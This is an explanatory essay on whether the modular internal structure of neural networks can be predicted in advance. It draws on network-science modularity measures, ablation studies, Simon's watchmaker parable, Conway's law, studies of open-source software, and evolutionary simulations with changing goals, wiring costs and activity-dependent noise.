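# Predicting the modular structure of advanced AI systems before looking inside them

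## What a module is, and what it would mean to predict one

A module is a part of a system whose components interact more with each other than with the rest, or a part that carries out one function and can be damaged without harming the system's other functions. A car's brakes are a module in both senses. Engineers design machines with modules so that they can build, test and repair each one separately. Animals also have modules, such as the liver, although nobody designed them. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, fall somewhere in between, because people design the training process but that process produces the internal organisation. Many researchers still expect trained networks to contain parts with separate functions, and some think they can predict which parts before looking inside a network.

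Tests of behaviour can confirm that a system has some ability, but they cannot verify that it lacks one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. To check for a missing ability, an inspector has to examine the network itself, which may consist of many billions of unlabelled numbers. Predicting the network's parts would tell the inspector what to search for, and failing to find a predicted part would then be some evidence that the system lacks the ability that part would provide.

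### How a network comes by its structure

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is called the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each input.

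Training starts from random weights. For a language model, the training program feeds the network some text, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". No one assigns grammar to one group of neurons and arithmetic to another.

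The transformer, the design behind most current language models, does come with some ready-made components. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary neurons known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. All of them read from, and add to, a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. If h₀ is the stream at the start, then after L layers it is

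h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

so whatever one component writes remains available to every later one, unless something cancels it. The designers choose the number of heads and the size of the blocks. They do not choose what any head or neuron responds to, and a stream that everything can read puts no walls between functions. If there are walls, training built them.

### Four senses of modularity

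Whether a network counts as modular depends heavily on what one measures. *Structural modularity* is a division visible in the connections: dense links inside groups and few between them. The usual measure comes from network science. As Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, simply counting the links between groups is a poor guide, since putting every node into a single group always brings the count down to zero. The score he uses, Q, instead compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would put there. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives it in a convenient form:

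Q = sum over groups of [ l/M − (d/2M)² ],

where M is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the total of the group's degrees (a node's degree is the number of links that end at it).

Two triangles joined by one link between a corner of each have 7 links in total, so 2M = 14. Each triangle contains 3 links, and its degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Each therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² to the score, giving Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Moving one of the joining corners into the wrong group lowers the score to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group gives exactly 0. The highest possible score for two groups of equal size is 0.5.

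A Q score needs a baseline. By chance, a random graph has more links in some places than in others, so a search through its possible groupings will usually find one that scores above zero. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) works out what scores such graphs reach.

A deeper problem arises when the graph represents a neural network, because Q depends on weights, and weights need not reflect the flow of information. The strong connections into and out of a neuron count towards Q even if the neuron's bias is so low that it never activates on any real input. Two strong connections may also cancel each other out. Correlations between activations are not an easy substitute for weights, because two parts of a network can be correlated without any signal passing between them. Suppose a network counts the umbrellas and the puddles in photographs by two separate computations. Activity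 in the two parts will rise and fall together because umbrellas and puddles tend to appear together.

A network has *functional modularity* if disabling one part impairs one ability and spares others. The basic test is ablation, which means disabling part of a network, or replacing its activity, to see what the network can no longer do. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with six language models and 46 tasks. For each task, they picked out the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to matter most and replaced their activations with the values they had when the model was given an altered version of the problem. Accuracy on other tasks from the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks from different domains. In the middle and later layers, neurons for different domains sat side by side, so functional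 modules do not require separate compartments in the architecture.

Finding that damage impairs one task and spares another proves little by itself, because the impaired task may simply be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. A difference in difficulty alone cannot produce both results. Even so, ablation can understate a part's role, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss.

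Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with networks made of two densely wired halves, 100 neurons each, and varied the number of links between them. Each half received an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half needed only to signal whether its digit was odd or even, so it could specialise in recognising its own digit. At Q = 0.35, about the score of the two triangles, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where about one in a hundred of the possible links between the halves remain in this set-up.

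They used three measures because none was satisfactory by itself. The obvious method, retraining only the output step of one half and testing how well it names a digit, gave very good results even when the half's internal weights were random, because its activity still carried enough of the original image for the new output step to use. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found a related ambiguity. Grouping neurons by how they responded to inputs gave consistently different groups from grouping them by their effects on the output, so "function" can mean at least two things even when no neurons are disabled.

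*Subspace modularity* is functional modularity whose parts are directions in the combined activity of many neurons rather than separate sets of neurons. Suppose one neuron has activation a + b and another has a − b, and that task A needs a while task B needs b. Both neurons respond to both quantities, which is called mixed selectivity. Silencing either neuron disrupts both tasks, so testing neurons one at a time reveals no modules. But the sum of the two activations depends only on a, and their difference only on b. Subtracting the average of the two activations from each neuron therefore removes a and disrupts only task A, while setting both neurons to that average removes b and disrupts only task B. Together, these results are a double dissociation.

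Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for modules in three stages. They first try sorting whole neurons into groups, then allow any rotation of the axes, and finally allow axes that are not at right angles. In some trained networks, they found modules that the analysis of single neurons had missed.

Of the senses of modularity, *informational modularity* places the fewest constraints on a system's layout. It requires only that the system's memory keep the distinctions needed for each group of tasks, wherever it stores them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) introduces the idea and derives it from a selection theorem, a proof that any system meeting a stated standard of performance must have a certain internal property. Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor faces some tasks about doors (is the laboratory locked?)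 and others about its battery (can it reach the depot?), and has to remember both facts because neither is visible from the corridor. It could do so with a single number: 0 for locked and low, 1 for locked and charged, 2 for open and low, 3 for open and charged. That number keeps every distinction that either group of tasks requires, but it has no internal links or separate directions, and erasing it destroys both abilities. A robot with two separate stores would fail the informational test if the store for the door no longer recorded whether it was locked.

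Many researchers currently look for circuits, which are not quite modules. A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that suffices for one task. One much-studied circuit lets a language model complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The attention heads that suffice for this task may also do other things. If they are also part of a dozen other circuits, ablating them will damage a dozen other abilities.

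### What counts as an advance prediction

An advance prediction is a claim about internal structure that someone derives from the task, data, training or architecture before inspection, and states precisely enough that inspection could refute it. Much of the work on modules in networks makes no such prediction. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, sorts a language model's neurons into groups, and another model labels each group from the texts that activate it most. The researchers set the number of groups by hand. With 10 groups, one received the label "Algorithmic Programming"; with 20, it split into several narrower ones. The grouping may be useful, but nobody had predicted a programming module, so finding one confirmed no theory.

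Han and colleagues come closer to a prediction, because they took their four domains (language, and formal, social and physical reasoning) from brain research before examining any network, and ablation could have contradicted them by showing equal damage everywhere. But their premises concern the human brain. Applying them to a language model requires assuming that the domains are separate because of the tasks themselves, and not because of some peculiarity of biology.

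Predictions also differ in how specific they are. The table gives examples for an imaginary network that has learned to play chess and translate French.

| What the prediction specifies | Example | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: that modules will form | The network will contain functional modules | Every ablation that harms one ability harms the rest about equally |
| Dividing lines: which functions they will separate | Chess and French will have separate modules | There are modules, but they separate short inputs from long ones |
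| Content: what each will represent | The chess module will represent the piece on each square | The module keeps a list of moves and no board |
| Location: where each will lie | The chess module will lie in the middle layers | Disabling the middle layers leaves chess intact |

An argument can establish one of these without establishing the others. Nayebi's result concerns content and does not determine location, as the robot's single number illustrates. Existence looks like the safest prediction, but a claim that modules will form has to specify a sense of modularity and a baseline. Without them it risks being impossible to refute, because some grouping of almost any network will score above zero on Q.

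### Whether there is anything to predict

The argument for predictability is that few designs can solve a hard enough task, so any two systems that solve it will resemble each other inside. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks with similar layers, both solving a sufficiently hard task and neither using more neurons than it needs. If the networks' last layers are the same up to a linear map, their earlier layers must also match, down to individual neurons. They conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable".

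The theorem's result depends heavily on its conditions. Trained networks usually have spare capacity, and the theorem assumes that the networks match at the last layer. Two networks could also converge on the same structure without that structure being divided into modules. Someone who accepts the theorem can apply findings from one inspected network to the next, but needs a further argument to predict what their common structure will be.

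The opposing view is that many internal designs give the same behaviour, so one must look inside a system to know which design it has. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this as a common motive for studying the internals of networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers direct evidence for this view, reporting structurally distinct circuits that carry out the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). It compares this with biology, where different structures can also do the same job.

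Some of this evidence also suggests that inspection alone does not settle how a system works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes small-scale experiments in which the usual criteria failed, at every stage of the analysis, to single out one explanation of a fixed behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that when several mechanisms in a system each suffice for the same behaviour, finding a plausible explanation can become too easy. If investigators write down a hypothesis before looking, what they find can at least prove it wrong.

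The variety of designs counts more against detailed predictions than against general ones. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the claim that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, but less for the claim that they arrive at the same internal representations. If two networks run the same algorithm on different sets of neurons, a prediction about which neurons make up a module would fail for at least one of them, but a prediction about how functions are divided among modules could still hold for both.

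## Organisations and the products they build

The oldest general argument that complex systems will be modular is about how they form. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon observed that firms, living things and molecules all consist of parts that are themselves made of parts. He proposed that they share this structure because systems without it take too long to form. Later writers on software and management reached a similar conclusion from the limits on what people can understand and communicate. Whether these arguments apply to a trained network depends on how closely training resembles the processes these writers had in mind.

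### Rooms and watches

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example is a building with perfect outside insulation, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will even out after a few hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over hours, and over days it responds only to their average temperatures. Near decomposability is close to structural modularity, but it adds a timescale, which is how long an investigator can make sense of one part's behaviour without considering the rest.

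Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. To explain why so many real ones are, he told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He has 111 assemblies to complete (100 + 10 + 1), but when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

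Simon estimated the difference in speed from three ratios, assuming a 1% chance of interruption each time either man adds a part. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes. Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5). Tempus also needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, because he finishes only about 44 attempts in a million, while Hora finishes nine in ten. The result is 20 × 20,000 / 111, or roughly 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

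An exact calculation gives about half as much. To place n parts in a row, a watchmaker must first place n − 1, then try one more, and with probability 0.01 start again. The expected number of placements E(n) therefore satisfies E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n), which works out as

E(n) = (0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01.

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this comes to about 2,316,000 placements. For Hora, it is 10.57 placements per assembly, or about 1,174 for all 111. The ratio is about 1,970. Simon's figure is too high because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the number Hora loses when interrupted, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten.

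The rate of interruption matters far more to the argument than the factor of two, which makes little difference. If the phone never rang, Tempus would need 1,000 placements and Hora 1,110, so the modular method would be slower. It becomes faster only when the chance of an interruption exceeds roughly one in 5,000. The story gives a reason to expect sub-assemblies in a watch, but no way to work out which gears each will contain.

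### Dividing up the work

Software engineers use modules because nobody can keep a whole large program in mind. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that takes lines of text, rotates each line through every possible starting word ("two red foxes", "red foxes two", "foxes two red"), and prints all the results in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing) and another that controls their sequence. In the alternative, each module hides from the others a decision that the programmers might later want to change. For example, only one module depends on how the computer stores the text, and the others call it to get characters.

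Parnas called this principle information hiding. If the programmers change how the text is stored, they must alter every module in the step-by-step design, but only one in the alternative. The alternative also lets them start work on separate modules earlier, because they have less to agree on first.

However, Parnas noted that the two designs could produce identical running programs. He used "module" to mean "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", so the divisions might exist only in the documents and code that people read, and someone inspecting the running program could miss them. A trained network has no equivalent of those documents, and its weights are already the running program.

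Parnas gave advice on how to divide a program, but *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968) argued that the structure of the organisation has usually determined the division already. Two parts of a product can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, so parts whose designers never communicate will not connect. The number of possible pairs of people is roughly half the square of the organisation's size, so a large organisation has to restrict who talks to whom, and its products lack the corresponding connections. In one of Conway's examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

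Conway's law, as people now call it, is more specific than the story of the watchmakers because it predicts where the boundaries in a product will fall. Anyone with an accurate chart of who talks to whom in the organisation could make that prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong. But Conway supported the law mainly with anecdotes, and he later recalled that *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis.

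### What studies of real products found

The modern version of the claim is the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that the technical links in a product will match the ties among the people who make it, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer. In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested it on pairs of programs that do the same job. One program in each pair came from a scattered open-source community, such as the 138 contributors to the accounting program GnuCash, and the other came from a smaller team that mostly worked in one place.

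Their measure was propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. Suppose a program has six files, A to F, where A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could affect E, C and A. Counting each file as connected to itself, 15 of the 36 ordered pairs of files have such a connection, so the propagation cost is 42%.

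| Type of program | Open-source community | Close-knit team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

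The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in all five categories. If the type of organisation made no difference, this would happen about once in 32 trials. MacCormack and colleagues put the largest difference at a factor of eight, although their figures give about six. The number of direct links does not explain the results. Gnumeric had a slightly larger share of the possible direct links than StarCalc, but less than half the propagation cost.

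Gnumeric was nevertheless an outlier among the open-source programs. MacCormack and colleagues checked its records and found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%, so it may not have been a loosely organised project. That would fit the hypothesis, but they looked for this explanation only after seeing the anomaly. They also considered that spreadsheets may need more interconnected designs. StarCalc's score, the highest in the table, fits that explanation equally well.

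The direction of causation is also uncertain. The volunteers may have created fewer dependencies because they rarely communicated, as Conway would expect. Alternatively, the designers may have chosen a modular structure to attract volunteers, or volunteers may have joined only projects that were already easy to work on. MacCormack and colleagues cannot rule out the last possibility because they included only open-source projects that had succeeded.

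Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies across many industries, including software, cars and aircraft. Of the 50 that examined whether ties within and between firms matched technical dependencies, 70% found a strong match, 22% a partial one and 8% none. Of 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of them about software, only five found a strong match and ten found none. In these projects, volunteers formed short-lived groups to work on closely linked tasks, or the core developers contributed to many modules at once. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital tools that let people coordinate without the usual ties.

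These findings are compatible with the matched pairs. A scattered community could write more modular code than a company even if its members ignore module boundaries when choosing what to work on. But a chart of who works with whom would then be a poor guide to where those boundaries lie.

Mirroring also has drawbacks. Colfer and Baldwin found ten studies in which firms did badly because they divided up their work before they understood how the parts of the product depended on each other. Ford, for example, moved quickly to hand the design of car modules to its suppliers and failed, whereas Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. In five other studies, firms organised around an existing design could not respond when a rival design appeared.

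According to Colfer and Baldwin, planned modules very commonly collapse into one large interconnected system inside firms, where people can easily talk to each other. This is perhaps the most relevant finding for neural networks. Firms can prevent the collapse, but it takes deliberate effort. Open-source developers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex. A team at Netscape then rewrote it to be more modular while keeping the same functions, so the browser's task evidently permitted both structures.

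### Whether the premises hold for a trained network

Simon, Parnas and Conway were not writing about networks trained by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of weights to reduce error), so applying their arguments to such networks is inference. Each argument rests on a different premise, and none of these premises seems to hold for a single network trained end to end by one process.

If training is interrupted, a half-trained network still works, though it makes more errors than a fully trained one, and engineers can resume from a saved copy of its weights. Another of Simon's examples, cracking a safe, is closer to training. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. In this example, signs of progress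 serve the same purpose as stable sub-assemblies.

Gradient descent also gives signs of progress, but the weights do not need to be as independent as the dials, because the training program calculates each weight's adjustment from the current values of all the others. A network can therefore improve steadily without forming any part that works by itself. The closest equivalent to a phone call is a change of task, as in evolution under changing goals, because training on a new task can overwrite weights used for an old one.

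No separate groups design the parts of a network, so Conway's argument applies only if the parts themselves have trouble communicating. A transformer's components share a residual stream, which makes it more like a firm whose staff can easily talk to each other than a community of volunteers who never meet. It therefore resembles the firms in which Colfer and Baldwin found that modules collapse. The stream's limited capacity may force components to compete for space, but because they all share that limit, it gives no reason to separate one particular group of components from another.

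Researchers can impose the missing restriction on communication, as Béna and Goodman did by cutting links between the halves of their network. If their result holds more widely, parts of a network take on separate functions only when there is very little communication between them. In a doctoral thesis on modularity in neural networks, Béna (2026) still describes the causal mechanisms linking structure to function as poorly understood.

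Programmers hide each module's details from the other modules because they cannot keep track of every dependency. Gradient descent takes all the dependencies between weights into account, whether or not anyone understands them, so it does not require modules that a person could study one at a time. Human limits matter again when researchers inspect the trained network. Simon warned that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding, and he left open how far the world only looks hierarchical for that reason. A researcher who finds modules in a network may likewise have found the part of it that is easiest to understand.

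*Modularity is the Bedrock of…* (2026), which cites Simon and makes the comparison with AI directly, is more optimistic. It describes a convergence towards modular designs across AI research, and counts the stacked layers of deep networks as inherently modular. But people choose those layers, as they do the built-in sub-networks of some models. The convergence is therefore good evidence that engineers prefer modular designs, as Parnas would expect of anyone who has to understand and modify what they build, but much weaker evidence that training will create further divisions within the structure they provide.

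### Systems assembled from several models

Many AI products consist of more than one network. A company might combine a language model with a search engine, a tool that runs code, and a second model that checks the answers. Here people assemble the parts, and all three premises plausibly apply, although this too is an inference from work on other kinds of product.

The developers of the language model and the search engine may work for different firms and never speak to each other, so their products have to connect through a published interface. Conway's law predicts that the system will have a boundary where the firms do. The company building the system will also want to replace the language model when a better one appears, so it has a reason to hide the model's workings behind an interface that passes only text. If the project to build the checking model fails, the other components still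 work, much as Hora's finished sub-assemblies stayed intact when he was interrupted. An investigator could test the prediction by replacing the search engine and counting how many other components need changes.

Even a clean boundary of this kind would not guarantee functional modularity. The language model may have learned many of the facts that the search engine supplies, so disabling the search engine might do less damage than one would expect from a diagram of the system. The boundary may also weaken if engineers train two of the models together and let the error signal pass between them, since each model could then adapt to details of the other that the interface was supposed to hide. Conway's argument also gives no basis for predicting what lies inside each model, because the division of labour between firms stops at the interface.

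## Evolved networks under changing goals and wiring costs

Even without separate teams of designers, pressures during training might divide a network into modules. Biologists have looked for such pressures in evolution for decades. If they knew which pressures produce modules, a researcher could check whether those pressures act on a particular network and predict whether it is modular without looking inside.

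Most of the experiments use simulated evolution. A program generates a population of random networks and scores each one on a task. It then copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the scoring and copying for thousands of generations. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates which changes will help.

### Two tasks in one network

The primate brain identifies objects along one pathway and processes their locations along another. In *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) used small neural networks to test whether this division has advantages. Each network received a 5 × 5 grid showing one of nine patterns in one of nine positions, and had to output both the pattern and the position. Bullinaria (2001), who reused the task in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, reports that networks learned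 more easily if the two jobs had separate hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) than if every hidden neuron served both.

The usual explanation is interference. Suppose a hidden neuron helps compute both the pattern and the position. Reducing the pattern error requires raising one of the neuron's incoming weights by 0.3, while reducing the position error requires lowering it by 0.2. Training raises the weight by 0.1, which is too little for the first task and the wrong direction for the second. Separate neurons would allow the right adjustment for each task. This explanation predicts where modules divide as well as whether they exist, because boundaries should fall between tasks that require conflicting changes to the same neurons.

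Bullinaria tested whether the advantage would make modules evolve. He simulated a population of 200 networks with 18 hidden neurons each. The networks learned by gradient descent during their lifetimes, and inherited their learning rates and the number of hidden neurons that served the pattern, the position or both. When training minimised the squared error, the number of neurons serving both fell almost to zero. When it minimised cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, the population evolved a completely non-modular design, and these networks learned better than the modular ones. Doubling the number of hidden neurons barely changed the result for cross-entropy. For squared error, modules then evolved in some runs but not in others, and a different random seed could change the outcome.

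The two measures differ in how strongly they correct a confident mistake. If an output neuron with the usual S-shaped response gives y when the target is t, the correction is proportional to

(y − t) × y(1 − y) for squared error, and y − t for cross-entropy.

For y = 0.01 and t = 0.9, the squared-error gradient is about −0.009 and the cross-entropy gradient is −0.89. Under squared error, an output that interference has pushed to the wrong extreme therefore recovers very slowly, which may be why separate neurons helped so much. Language models train on cross-entropy, whose gradient stays large in this case. Bullinaria's networks were tiny, but his result is still a reason to doubt that interference alone will divide a language model into modules.

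Even if modular networks perform better, evolution may not find them. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), Tosh studied networks with 96 inputs and 48 hidden neurons, a size at which earlier work had found a slight advantage for a fixed modular design. Tosh started with every input connected to every hidden neuron and let connections switch on and off at random. In every simulation where the wiring changed gradually, the networks settled on non-modular designs. Simulations that created modules by duplicating an existing part looked more promising.

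Whether modules evolve also depends on the type of mutation. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that mutations that multiply connection strengths can produce modules, while mutations that add random numbers to them do so only in special situations. Knowing that modules would help with a task is therefore not enough to predict that a network will have them.

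### Goals that share their parts

Kashtan and Alon proposed a different cause in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, towards the goal

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every few generations, they switched to a second goal that had OR in place of AND, and later switched back. The two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal gets only half the answers right for the other. But if the circuit has one part for each XOR and a last gate that combines their outputs, only the last gate has to change.

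Circuits evolved under a fixed goal were non-modular. Under alternating goals, they developed a separate part for each XOR, and after a switch they needed only a few generations to solve the new goal perfectly. Goals that changed at random, without common sub-problems, did not seem to be enough to produce modularity. Kashtan and Alon proposed that repeated switching guides the population to a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and that this region seems to correspond to modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

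This theory predicts what the modules will do as well as that they will exist. Anyone who knew the two goals could have predicted that the circuit would have two main parts, each computing an XOR. However, changing goals may not have been the only pressure towards modularity, because the original set-up also penalised networks with more than a certain number of components.

### A price on connections

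Changing goals can only explain the modules in animals if natural environments change in the right way and often enough, and nobody knows how many do. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a selection pressure that does not depend on the environment changing. Connections between neurons require material, energy and time, so natural selection may favour networks with fewer and shorter connections, and modules could be a side effect of this.

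They used a task that Kashtan and Alon had also tried. A network receives eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. The network must detect whether there is an object on both sides. In half of the experiments, only performance affected which networks reproduced. In the other half, a connection cost mattered too, although it counted only a quarter of the time. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections, with the hidden neurons placed to minimize that sum. Each version ran 50 times, for 25,000 generations each time.

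| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the left and right inputs fell into separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solved the left half exactly and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |
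| Median generations to adapt to the opposite change | 222.5 | 12 |

To find out why the wiring cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found perfect networks of every kind, including ones with high wiring costs and no modules, so selection for performance alone does not favour modular networks. But the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs were all highly modular. Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length had the same effect. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not have this effect, so the modules depended on selection and not just on a tendency to lose connections.

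These results are good evidence that a connection cost produces structural modules in small evolved networks, but weaker evidence about where the boundaries between modules will fall. A researcher who predicted a split between left and right would have been wrong in 44% of the runs, even though that split is obvious from the task. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate parts, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were black. A connection cost can therefore produce high Q even when the task has no matching division.

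The result may also depend on evolution. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks with a bias towards short connections became more modular as they learned. Other researchers questioned whether that finding was general, because it did not recur with other learning algorithms.

### The 2022 project on modularity

John Wentworth's essay *Evolution of Modularity* asks why biological evolution produces modular organisms when simulated evolution usually produces non-modular systems. In 2022, Wentworth mentored a small group at the research programme AI Safety Camp that took up the question. The group wanted a theorem that would specify exactly when modules arise in any system, including modern neural networks. They published their work in posts that CallumMcDougall (2022) collected in *Selection Theorems*.

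The group took four candidate causes of modularity from biology. Two were changing goals and connection costs. A third was specialisation, which Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) had studied in simulated gene networks in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*. Modules formed in these networks after selection for new patterns of gene activity in particular parts of the body or under particular conditions, apparently because modules reduced interference between groups of genes. The fourth was that some adaptations might be practically impossible without modules. The group doubted this because non-modular networks seemed able to learn the tasks researchers had tried.

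They also tried to define a modular change of goal, which earlier work had left to intuition. Under their definition, a change is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that differ only within a single module. If that module contains a tenth of the weights, adapting to the new goal means searching a tenth as many dimensions. But the definition guarantees only that a modular solution exists, and the group recognised that a non-modular network might need even fewer changes.

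In their own experiments, the networks stayed non-modular when the goals alternated in the eight-pixel task, across many mutation rates, selection methods and population sizes. This was not a strict replication, because the group did not copy the original selection method exactly and did not attempt the logic circuits. Clune and colleagues did get modules from alternating goals in their simulations, provided the goals changed quickly enough. The effect seems to be real in some set-ups but easy to lose.

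The group suggested that alternating between the same two goals may favour networks tuned to that one switch. A better test would use a large set of goals with common sub-problems and never repeat a goal. This was one of ten experiments they invited others to run. They also proposed giving neurons positions and penalising longer connections, testing sub-problems that must be solved in sequence, checking whether larger networks are more modular, and comparing measures of modularity. The comparison was urgent because the same network could be significantly modular by one measure and not by another.

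### Changing goals under gradient descent

One reader of the proposals tested a version of changing goals by training networks on pairs of handwritten digits, x and y, placed side by side. Some networks learned to output x + y, and others ax + by, where the whole numbers a and b changed after every ten passes through the data. If a network handled the two digits separately, replacing one digit should leave many activations unchanged. The average change, relative to the size of the activations, was about 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the changing goals. The smaller change under changing goals fits the prediction, but there were only about four runs of each kind, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

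*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) describes a larger experiment with 50,000 small photographs. After every pass through the photographs, the goal switched between recognising aeroplanes and recognising trucks. In the example run, the network finished with a Q of 0.204, compared with 0.187 for a network that learned only aeroplanes and an average of 0.142 for networks with random weights. It also learned to recognise ships and cats faster than the aeroplane-only network.

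Ordinary training therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the rise above random weights. Changing goals may not account for all of the rest, because the program also shrank the alternating network's weights by 1% each time, and shrinking them without changing the goal raised modularity too, though by less. The experiment supports a small effect of changing goals on structural modularity. It could not test a prediction about the dividing lines between modules, because no one knew which sub-problems aeroplanes and trucks had in common, beyond general features such as edges and curves.

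### Noise as a reason to keep functions apart

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, produced much clearer modules under gradient descent, without changing the goal. They started from the fact that noise in real neurons grows with activity. In some neurons it resembles Poisson noise, whose variance is proportional to the average firing rate.

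The main task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of just one input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, all connected to the next layer. Without noise, or with noise of the same size in every neuron, training found solutions that mixed the inputs and separated them later. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the connections divided into four groups, one for each input.

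The reason lies in how much damage the noise does. If neuron j has activation h_j and noise of variance σ²|h_j|^α, and W_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron i in the next layer, the expected squared error that the noise adds there is

σ² × sum over i and j of W_ij² |h_j|^α.

When α = 0, the error depends only on the squared weights, not on the activations. Minimising it is then equivalent to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step.

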